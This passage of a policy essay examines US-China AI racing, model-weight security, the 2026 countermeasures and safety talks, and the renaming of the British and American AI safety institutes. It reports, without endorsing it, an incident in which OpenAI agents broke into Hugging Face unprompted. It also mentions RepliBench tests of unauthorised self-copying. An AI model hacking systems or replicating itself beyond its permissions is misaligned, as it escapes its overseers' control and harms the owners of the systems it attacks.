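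The obvious weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that spies and satellites may not detect enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such deterrence would need, including clear red lines that each side can monitor and a credible threat against anyone who crosses them, and says it is unclear whether AI will meet these requirements. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. An advance in method might leave no visible trace.

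Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict, which helps a saboteur pass off an attack as bad luck. That unpredictability also makes it easy for a spy to misjudge how far along a rival is. A mistaken report could lead to an attack on a harmless project or let a dangerous one go ahead.

If observation is this unreliable, leaving American labs open to Chinese spies is a poor way to reassure China. The spies might take the weights and still misread the programme. Inspections would be compatible with good security, because an inspector can check what a data centre is doing without taking a copy of the model. But no government has yet agreed to such inspections.

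### The "Manhattan Trap"

Futerman, who had criticised Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization, developed a further objection with Corin Katzke in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then argue that an American project to build superintelligence first would defeat itself whether or not its security worked.

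Without strong security, spies can get in and China keeps pace, with the United States doing much of its research for it. Strong security reduces the risk of theft but raises the risk of war, because China may attack before the project is finished if its spies can't get in. This is the worry of Futerman's discussed earlier.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a war with China. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. Or China might decide not to risk a war because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but the race would then have to be so close that it left no time for safety.

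Their argument is strongest against people who share both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker as a prediction, because governments have often let a rival acquire a frightening weapon. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, and decided against it. Security is also a matter of degree. If China had an even chance of stealing the weights, it would have less reason to start a war than if it had no chance, though the American lead would also be less dependable.

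Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather refrain from racing as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If q is the chance that the other country refrains, the expected score is 10q for refraining and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so a country should refrain if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will. They therefore think that even imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

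Better security could weaken that conclusion by making racing alone more valuable. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. But Katzke and Futerman score racing alone so low mostly for reasons unrelated to theft. They expect it to bring a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a few people at home gaining unchecked power, and protecting the weights removes none of these risks.

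*Against racing to AGI* (2025) connects theft more directly to the choice of whether to race. It scores mutual restraint at 3 and at first scores racing alone at 4, which makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does. It then lowers the score for racing alone to 3, partly because AI companies can't yet stop a state from stealing their models, so a decisive lead is unlikely to last. Other reasons include sabotage and the gradual pace of AI progress. Good security would remove one argument for restraint but leave the others.

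### How much lead is there to protect?

All these arguments are easier to make about a lead of a year or more than about the current US lead. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best publicly available closed ones. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on December 3, 2026, far short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

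The lead is longer by other measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). These estimates also exclude the stronger models that American labs have not released, and a thief who stole one of those would gain more than three months.

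In the invented example, a three-month lead changes the result, because strong security then adds only 2.1 usable months. Even if the leader spends its entire lead on safety, the chance of disaster is 22.3% with strong security and 19.4% with weak security. Strong security lowers the chance of disaster only when the lead exceeds about seven months. This comparison is a little unfair, because coming second by three months may not be much of a loss, in which case security would also cause less extra racing. It is fair if a few months could decide the outcome, as Aschenbrenner thought.

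Chinese labs have come this close without any publicly known theft of weights. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions on labs that distil American models by fraud, but expects that stopping such distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company trained it, and regards Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as its own invention. Protecting weights mostly guards against a possible larger loss in future.

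### A leader that slowed down

On November 30, 2026, Amodei partly answered the question of whether a leader would use its lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). No incident had forced the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

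A six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's late start on its training run holds back the whole field by much less than six weeks because its smaller-scale research continued and its competitors did not have to stop. America's lead gives its labs little time for safety unless they slow down together.

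Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time voluntarily, which Aschenbrenner doubted. It also shows that security work can slow development directly, since improving security was one reason for waiting. It is poor evidence that a long lead over China makes companies careful, because Anthropic waited when the lead was short. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's at the time, so Anthropic was also risking its position among US companies. Concern about danger seems to explain the delay better than the size of the lead over China does.

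### Measures and countermeasures in 2026

If protecting AI speeds up the US–China race, American restrictions should provoke Chinese ones, and vice versa. The order of events in 2026 appears to fit this pattern.

| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Regulators stop Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus |
| June | The government bars foreigners from two Anthropic models, then lifts the ban | |
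| July | The Treasury Secretary threatens sanctions over distillation | Officials discuss limiting access to leading models and prosecuting AI theft |
| September | Three security agencies issue a warning about distillation | The commerce ministry rejects it and promises countermeasures |
| October | | The government proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November | A rule requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | |

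The July discussions in Beijing, which came within weeks of the American ban on foreign users, look like imitation. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) relays a Reuters report that officials had met with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to China's most advanced models. The officials also considered using the national security law against anyone who stole or leaked Chinese AI technology.

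But Anthropic's Mythos had also made Chinese officials worry about the security of their own networks. They would have worried about this even if the United States had never restricted anyone's access. The discussions also cannot have been a reply to the American threat of sanctions, because reports of them appeared by July 7, two weeks before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese labs of building their models on "theft".

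The draft export controls from October are the best evidence of a reaction, because China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures only weeks earlier. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, and would control the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts technology that is already public and foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. A government that wanted to retaliate could have drafted something harsher. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with the Chinese government having begun to think its own technology is worth stealing.

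The American rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, would probably have come without China's October draft. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and press reports show that Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The rule closes this gap in chip controls that began in October 2022, before warnings about stolen weights were common.

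Export bans, sanctions and accusations provoke governments much more visibly than protecting weights does. China's reaction was clearer in an older case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, describes China's bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation for American controls on chips. None of the Chinese measures of 2026 responded to an American lab's decision to encrypt its weights or limit who could copy them.

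Countermeasures also differ from racing, which means developing AI faster or with less care out of fear of a rival. Export controls and laws against theft keep technology at home, and may slow its development by cutting researchers off from colleagues and customers. The chip rule could slow China considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely. If so, the American lead would grow while Chinese development slowed. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model raises the question of whether Moonshot would then test its models less carefully to catch up, which nothing published so far answers.

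Fear can also grow without any new measure. The Cairo Review's essay suggests that the greater danger may be that Beijing or Washington believes the other side is ahead. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might move against the island when they otherwise would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

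A cleaner test of how weight security affects racing would need an American lab to adopt much stronger protection without any new sanction or accusation against China. Researchers could then see whether Chinese labs spent more, released models sooner or tested them less. In 2026, new security measures coincided with chip controls, threats of sanctions and rapid improvement in the models, any of which could have changed what Chinese labs did.

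## Effects on safety cooperation with China and other countries

Countries that are racing to build AI can still make the race less dangerous by warning each other of accidents, comparing safety methods and agreeing on a few things that none of them will do. Critics of the security framing worry that it prevents this cooperation. A government that sees its rival mainly as a thief may treat a safety discovery as a secret to keep, and may distrust its own researchers for talking to the rival's. The rival may suspect that safety talks are really meant to hold it back.

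### What Beijing and Washington suspect

Chinese leaders have come close to voicing that suspicion openly. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi said in a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, that countries should keep AI "always under human control", and in the next sentence urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a blunter warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which said before official talks resumed that autumn that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks Chinese officials have seen Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and fear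 that it will use AI safety in the same way.

Beijing does not object to treating AI as a security matter, since Chinese officials were discussing their own national security law against AI theft that same month. The Associated Press interpreted Xi's remark as a complaint about American curbs on sharing technology (Ng and Chan 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). The phrase "human control" is less reassuring than it sounds to foreigners, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, as noted in one contribution to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

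According to an essay in The Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that the United States and China each take the other's growing control over its labs as proof of militarization. Chinese analysts point to Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and to its engineers inside the NSA. They conclude that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalized its labs. The essay found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, though such work would probably be secret.

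Beijing would worry about American spies using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks even if American safety advocates never warned about stolen weights. The further damage from accusations of theft is probably mostly to personal contacts between researchers, because the accusations make an ordinary conversation look like a possible leak. The investigations of American medical scientists suggest how damaging such suspicion can be.

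AI safety researchers kept working together, however. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. It kept that position during the China Initiative, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data end before warnings about stolen weights became common. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western groups have continued since then, and Thorbecke counts a dozen since 2023.

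### What rivals could share

Some safety research would help a rival build better AI, and some would not. Bucknall and colleagues propose judging a joint project by four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems in the world.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could reveal secrets about other important technology, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
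- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

They applied this test to four areas of research and judged the first two in the table less challenging than the others.

| Area | Example | A main risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
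| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A jointly run computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build something dangerous | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test teaches a rival how to get more out of its models | Harder |

Verification is relatively safe because it mostly confirms claims someone has already made. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. It let countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the flights would reveal. A partner could still build a flaw into a verification system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws.

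Evaluations are riskier than they look because testers who want to know the worst a model can do try to get its best performance, and some of their methods also help developers. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk, so Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out the harder areas entirely. They base their conclusions on judgment rather than measurement. They also don't assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so the easiest projects may not be the most useful.

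RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends the simpler rule of preferring non-technical subjects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of its examples, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and can teach Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of chips. Even an improvement in safety could backfire if it made China confident enough to put a slightly safer but still unreliable system into a weapon.

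By contrast, officials could discuss how to manage risks, which AI abilities should count as red lines, or how to run a safety institute, none of which requires explaining how to build anything. The United States might also learn from China's rules. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. Chinese companies have been slower to act, and only five of ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year.

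RAND's rule and the four risks lead to different conclusions about verification, which is highly technical but seldom helps anyone build a better model. The four risks are the better guide because they address the reason for being careful, though RAND's rule is easier for a diplomat to follow. RAND also considered the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most American methods anyway, and answered that a lead of even a few months could matter. That argument is weaker now than it was in January 2025, because the best Chinese model is only about three months behind and there are probably fewer methods left to leak.

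### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Each country considered the other its most dangerous enemy, and American law kept nearly everything about nuclear weapon design secret. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the exchange was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

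This is strong evidence that governments can cooperate on the safety of a technology even when they treat it as vital to national survival. It also suggests that agreements have the best chance when neither country has to give up anything it values, as with the locks. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have required both countries to hand over control of atomic energy.

But the United States did not always manage to share these locks. RAND notes that American and Soviet experts had already worked together, which made the exchange easier. The lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, although conditions were otherwise favourable. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them.

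If the same is true of AI, suspicion of personal contacts could do more lasting harm than secrecy about models. The United States could share a lock while keeping its bomb designs secret, but it had trouble sharing one with people its experts hardly knew. Encrypting a lab's weights doesn't stop its safety researchers from getting to know their Chinese counterparts, but a rule that makes every meeting with a Chinese researcher a problem for someone's security clearance could prevent an agreement ten years later. A handful of nuclear cases cannot prove this, and safety techniques are harder to share for AI because the training that makes a model safe is often part of what makes it useful, whereas a lock is separate from the bomb it protects.

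### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The main achievement was an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that November that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) criticizes the two governments for going more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Cairo Review attributes the renewed interest mainly to Mythos, so fear of an AI model seems to have given the two countries a reason to talk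 as well as to guard their networks.

The two governments published some of what followed, but other parts are known only from what officials told journalists.

| 2026 | What the leaders agreed or said | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| September | The countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written summaries from both governments |
| September | They will set up a communication channel for AI incidents | Written summaries from both governments |
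| September | They will jointly prevent the misuse of AI | A briefing by China's foreign minister |
| November | They should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control | A remark by Xi in China's written account |
| November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US Treasury Secretary |

The September commitments are the firmest. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and schedules the next exchange for November. The White House published the same two commitments but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both countries had agreed to use that term, although the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue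 amid AI tensions*). Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also told reporters that the two presidents thought their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). An American security official would be unlikely to put it that way.

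The November promise about military decisions is much weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention it. Its only sentence on AI gives Xi's view of what the countries should do. Neither government has explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so a human could be "involved" by choosing every target or by approving a list of a thousand at once.

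Accusations of theft and new restrictions continued throughout these months. In September, Bessent made the incident channel a priority in talks with Chinese officials before the summit, and three American agencies issued their warning about distillation. The American rule on foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Accusing China of theft therefore did not make talks impossible. It could still have kept them shallow, since the written commitments so far are to hold a dialogue and open a line of communication. But the Geneva talks, which took place a month before Aschenbrenner's essay made stolen weights a popular subject, also achieved little. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the Geneva talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States sent national security and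 technology officials to discuss particular risks.

Safety commitments could also become something to bargain with. An analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that the two countries' trade negotiators have taken over most of the coordination on AI, and it predicts that the dialogue will lean toward export controls. One practical reason for this is that the trade teams already meet often. But if China can trade a promise about safety for access to chips, it has a reason to withhold the promise until it is offered enough in return. Thorbecke argues that this is why talks about catastrophic risks should be kept separate from the economic contest.

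### Guarding weights together

The United States and China both have reason to fear model theft by groups that work for neither government, though theft is usually discussed as something China does to the United States. A gang that stole a model from one country could use it against hospitals in the other. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, and argues that neither country would benefit from this. The Cairo Review includes the security of model weights on its short agenda for talks involving China, and also suggests discussing model theft and threats from non-state groups.

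Bucknall and colleagues describe how such cooperation could work. Each lab would keep its own defences secret, but countries could agree on standards for protecting weights and on ways for an outsider to check that a lab meets them without seeing the weights. Nuclear inspections and international encryption standards are partial precedents. The standards would have to be fairly general, because detailed ones could reveal weaknesses in labs' existing systems.

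Each government may want its own labs to be secure and other countries' labs to be easy to spy on. An agreement to protect only against criminals and disloyal employees, roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, would largely avoid this problem. The most capable intelligence services would still have a good chance of getting in, so neither government would have to give up much spying. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend about the same level of protection, but their aim is to let rivals watch each other.

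China's leading labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so a joint standard for preventing theft of model weights would protect little unless it also covered which models are too dangerous to publish. Beijing might well see a request to stop publishing as containment, since free models are a large part of what China offers other countries. China's growing interest in keeping its best technology at home may change this.

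The incident channel would be a natural first step. If criminals stole a dangerous model, the developer's government could use the channel to warn the other government before the first attack. The channel could also prevent misunderstandings. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese officials might reasonably have taken this for an American attack. The Tsinghua center warns that governments could easily misread such an incident as deliberate escalation. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident among the safer subjects for cooperation, but the two governments have not published one.

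### Countries that depend on both

Most countries have no leading AI company, so their businesses and public services use American models, Chinese ones or both. In July 2026 the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy new American restrictions. A ban would do the most harm to small British firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American labs. The investment firm a16z estimates that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

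Chatham House also argues that both powers focus too much on who may have AI and too little on what it does. The model that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company and ran on American chips in an American data centre, so neither a ban on Chinese models nor sanctions for intellectual property theft would have prevented the attack. This criticism of those measures is fair, but it applies less to lab security in general, since tighter controls on a lab's own network might have contained the agents.

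China has used the dispute to present itself as the more generous partner. At the July conference, Xi welcomed the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Chatham House considers China's approach as competitive as the American one, because China wants the organization to counterbalance American influence over global rules. But a government that cannot train its own engineers may find the offer more useful than a warning about Chinese spies.

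American security measures can also exclude allies. The June directive on Anthropic's models shut out British safety researchers as completely as Chinese ones. By contrast, safety institutes anywhere can download Chinese open-weight models and test them thoroughly without asking permission, though criminals can also download them and remove their safeguards.

Countries outside the rivalry can help keep cooperation going. Britain and Singapore have both built software for testing models, and an international network of safety institutes has used both tools in a joint exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing tools like these are unlikely to expose national secrets. The United States and China were among the 30 countries that contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024. If a British or Singaporean institute finds a dangerous flaw, it can report it to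 both powers without either suspecting the other of trying to deceive it.

Safety cooperation would become harder if the world divided into an American-led group and a Chinese-led one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested that the United States lead an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China. The Cairo Review supports the idea and warns that if every serious forum excludes China, Beijing will have more reason to regard American safety rules as containment. In a divided world, a country that discovered a dangerous failure in a widely used model might report it only to its own side, while hospitals and power companies on the other side kept using the model.

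## Neutrality of the safety community and its relations with critics

A warning about a dangerous AI model does the most good when people on every side believe it, including Chinese officials, competing companies and voters of both parties. They have more reason to believe it if it comes from someone who doesn't speak for a state, company or party. Some critics think the safety community, a loose network of researchers, charities and advocates who worry about catastrophes from AI, is giving up this neutrality to gain influence over security officials.

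A researcher can be neutral in this sense and still honestly conclude that everyone would be safer if the United States stayed ahead of China. But if the same researcher then reports that a Chinese model is dangerous, readers in Beijing will wonder whether the researcher would have reported the same faults in an American model.

### What the security framing costs and buys

People who frame AI safety as lab security have to say who might steal the technology, and they nearly always name China. In January 2025, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger wrote a newspaper article about keeping America's AI advantage. Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and is known for a hard line on China. A reader in China could fairly conclude that the head of a company known for its concern with safety had taken America's side.

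It also becomes harder for safety researchers to stay neutral between companies. A researcher who repeats Anthropic's evidence about distillation may be right, but helps Anthropic make its case for restricting its rivals.

The security framing may make it easier to stay neutral between political parties. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, observed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, which it called "a highly partisan issue". By contrast, both Biden and Trump restricted sales of advanced chips to China. An American advocate who talks about Chinese theft can therefore get either party to listen, but sounds less neutral abroad.

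The security framing gives advocates access to officials. A defence official may have no interest in whether a chatbot deceives its users, but protecting secrets from foreign spies is part of the job. Arnold recommended the national security framing for this reason. Once officials are listening, an advocate can raise other dangers, such as losing control of a model. Futerman worries that by then the officials will care only about winning. The government institutes that test AI models offer some evidence of what happens to other safety work when security comes first.

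### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

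Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described what the institute was already doing, although the change also removed the topic of bias from its agenda.

The Center for AI Policy feared that a focus on criminals and enemies would neglect models that go wrong by themselves. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore these risks. He added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

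The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers without permission. That July it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, with no mention of enemies. In Britain, then, the security label did not push out the main concern of people who fear a catastrophe, and people who worry about discrimination by AI systems lost more than they did.

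The institute is only partly neutral between countries. Kyle told it to test models from anywhere, open or closed, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". But a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) promised to share the institute's research with Britain's allies, which leaves out China.

The institute's independence from companies also came into question. On the day of the name change, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and said that evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. A different government unit had negotiated the deal, and nobody has shown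 that it affected a test result. The objection is that outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

### Its American counterpart

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, said it would be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would keep testing models and writing guidance but pay more attention to what commercial AI could achieve.

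Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from public accountability towards speed and global competition.

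Events in 2026 favour Carvao's reading. The centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

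Critics of the new arrangement fear that the president's staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which could happen even if the critics are right.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First change of name | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| What it stopped | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Publishing its research, by August 2026 |
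| What it kept | Testing leading models, whatever their origin | Testing models and writing guidance |
| What it added | A criminal misuse team and closer ties to defence scientists | A role as industry's main contact in government |
| Loss of control | Research continued | Hard for outsiders to tell |

The US government evidently still does some testing, because NIST recently judged a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the best at cyberattacks among openly available models. But without published research, outsiders cannot check whether the centre still studies loss of control, or whether it tests American models as strictly as Chinese ones.

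The experience of Britain and the United States doesn't fit the idea that security language crowds out safety work. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and kept a well-funded programme on loss of control, while the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and ended up with a much weaker public body. A comparison of two countries proves little, especially when their governments differed in many other ways, but the wording seems to have mattered less than money, leadership and permission to publish.

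### Military AI and the meaning of "safety"

One group of critics has never accepted the safety community as a neutral judge of danger. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of threats to human survival to lower the standards for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

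Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how dangerous a technology is and democratic institutions should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of everyday life. Because he developed these methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should excuse anyone from using them.

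In established safety engineering, someone sets a limit, and engineers then have to show that a system meets it. One common scale grades safety equipment by how often it fails when needed, from at most one time in 10,000 for the strictest grade to at most one in ten for the loosest. A "safety case" is the structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its limit in a particular use.

AI companies borrowed the term "safety case", but Khlaaf and Myers West say the companies emptied it of meaning. A company may undertake to show that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or saying how small the chance must be. It may also test the model on general puzzles, which reveal little about whether it can pick out a military target. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They fear that officers who see the term will assume a system has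 passed the kind of examination required of other defence equipment. They also criticise the British institute for relying on general capability tests.

Their main example of the consequences is Gaza, where Israeli forces used general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

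A defender of the safety community could reply that Khlaaf and Myers West have treated two opposite arguments as one. Fear of an arms race is a reason to hurry, while fear of human extinction is usually a reason to slow down. Fear of extinction becomes a reason to hurry only if one also believes that a worse actor will otherwise build the technology first. Their criticism therefore applies well to Amodei and Pottinger's article, which they cite, but poorly to researchers who want everyone to stop.

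Khlaaf and Myers West also don't show that the rhetoric caused the lower standards. They cite a Pentagon task force that judged general-purpose models by their capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for rapid experiments. But they name no official who relaxed a requirement because of a warning about China or extinction, and armies have often rushed untested equipment into use without such warnings. Anthropic resisted one such use, autonomous killing, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a company was again deciding how much risk was acceptable, when elected bodies should have decided.

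The paper is also out of date in treating harmful independent action by models as largely speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The demand for limits that the public has agreed on does not depend on that point, and such an incident makes the demand more urgent.

Their argument is also compatible with lab security. They count unauthorised access to a model's weights among the dangers of using commercial AI in military systems. A company could protect the weights and set measurable limits for each military use without mentioning an arms race.

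### Nuclear comparisons and nationalization

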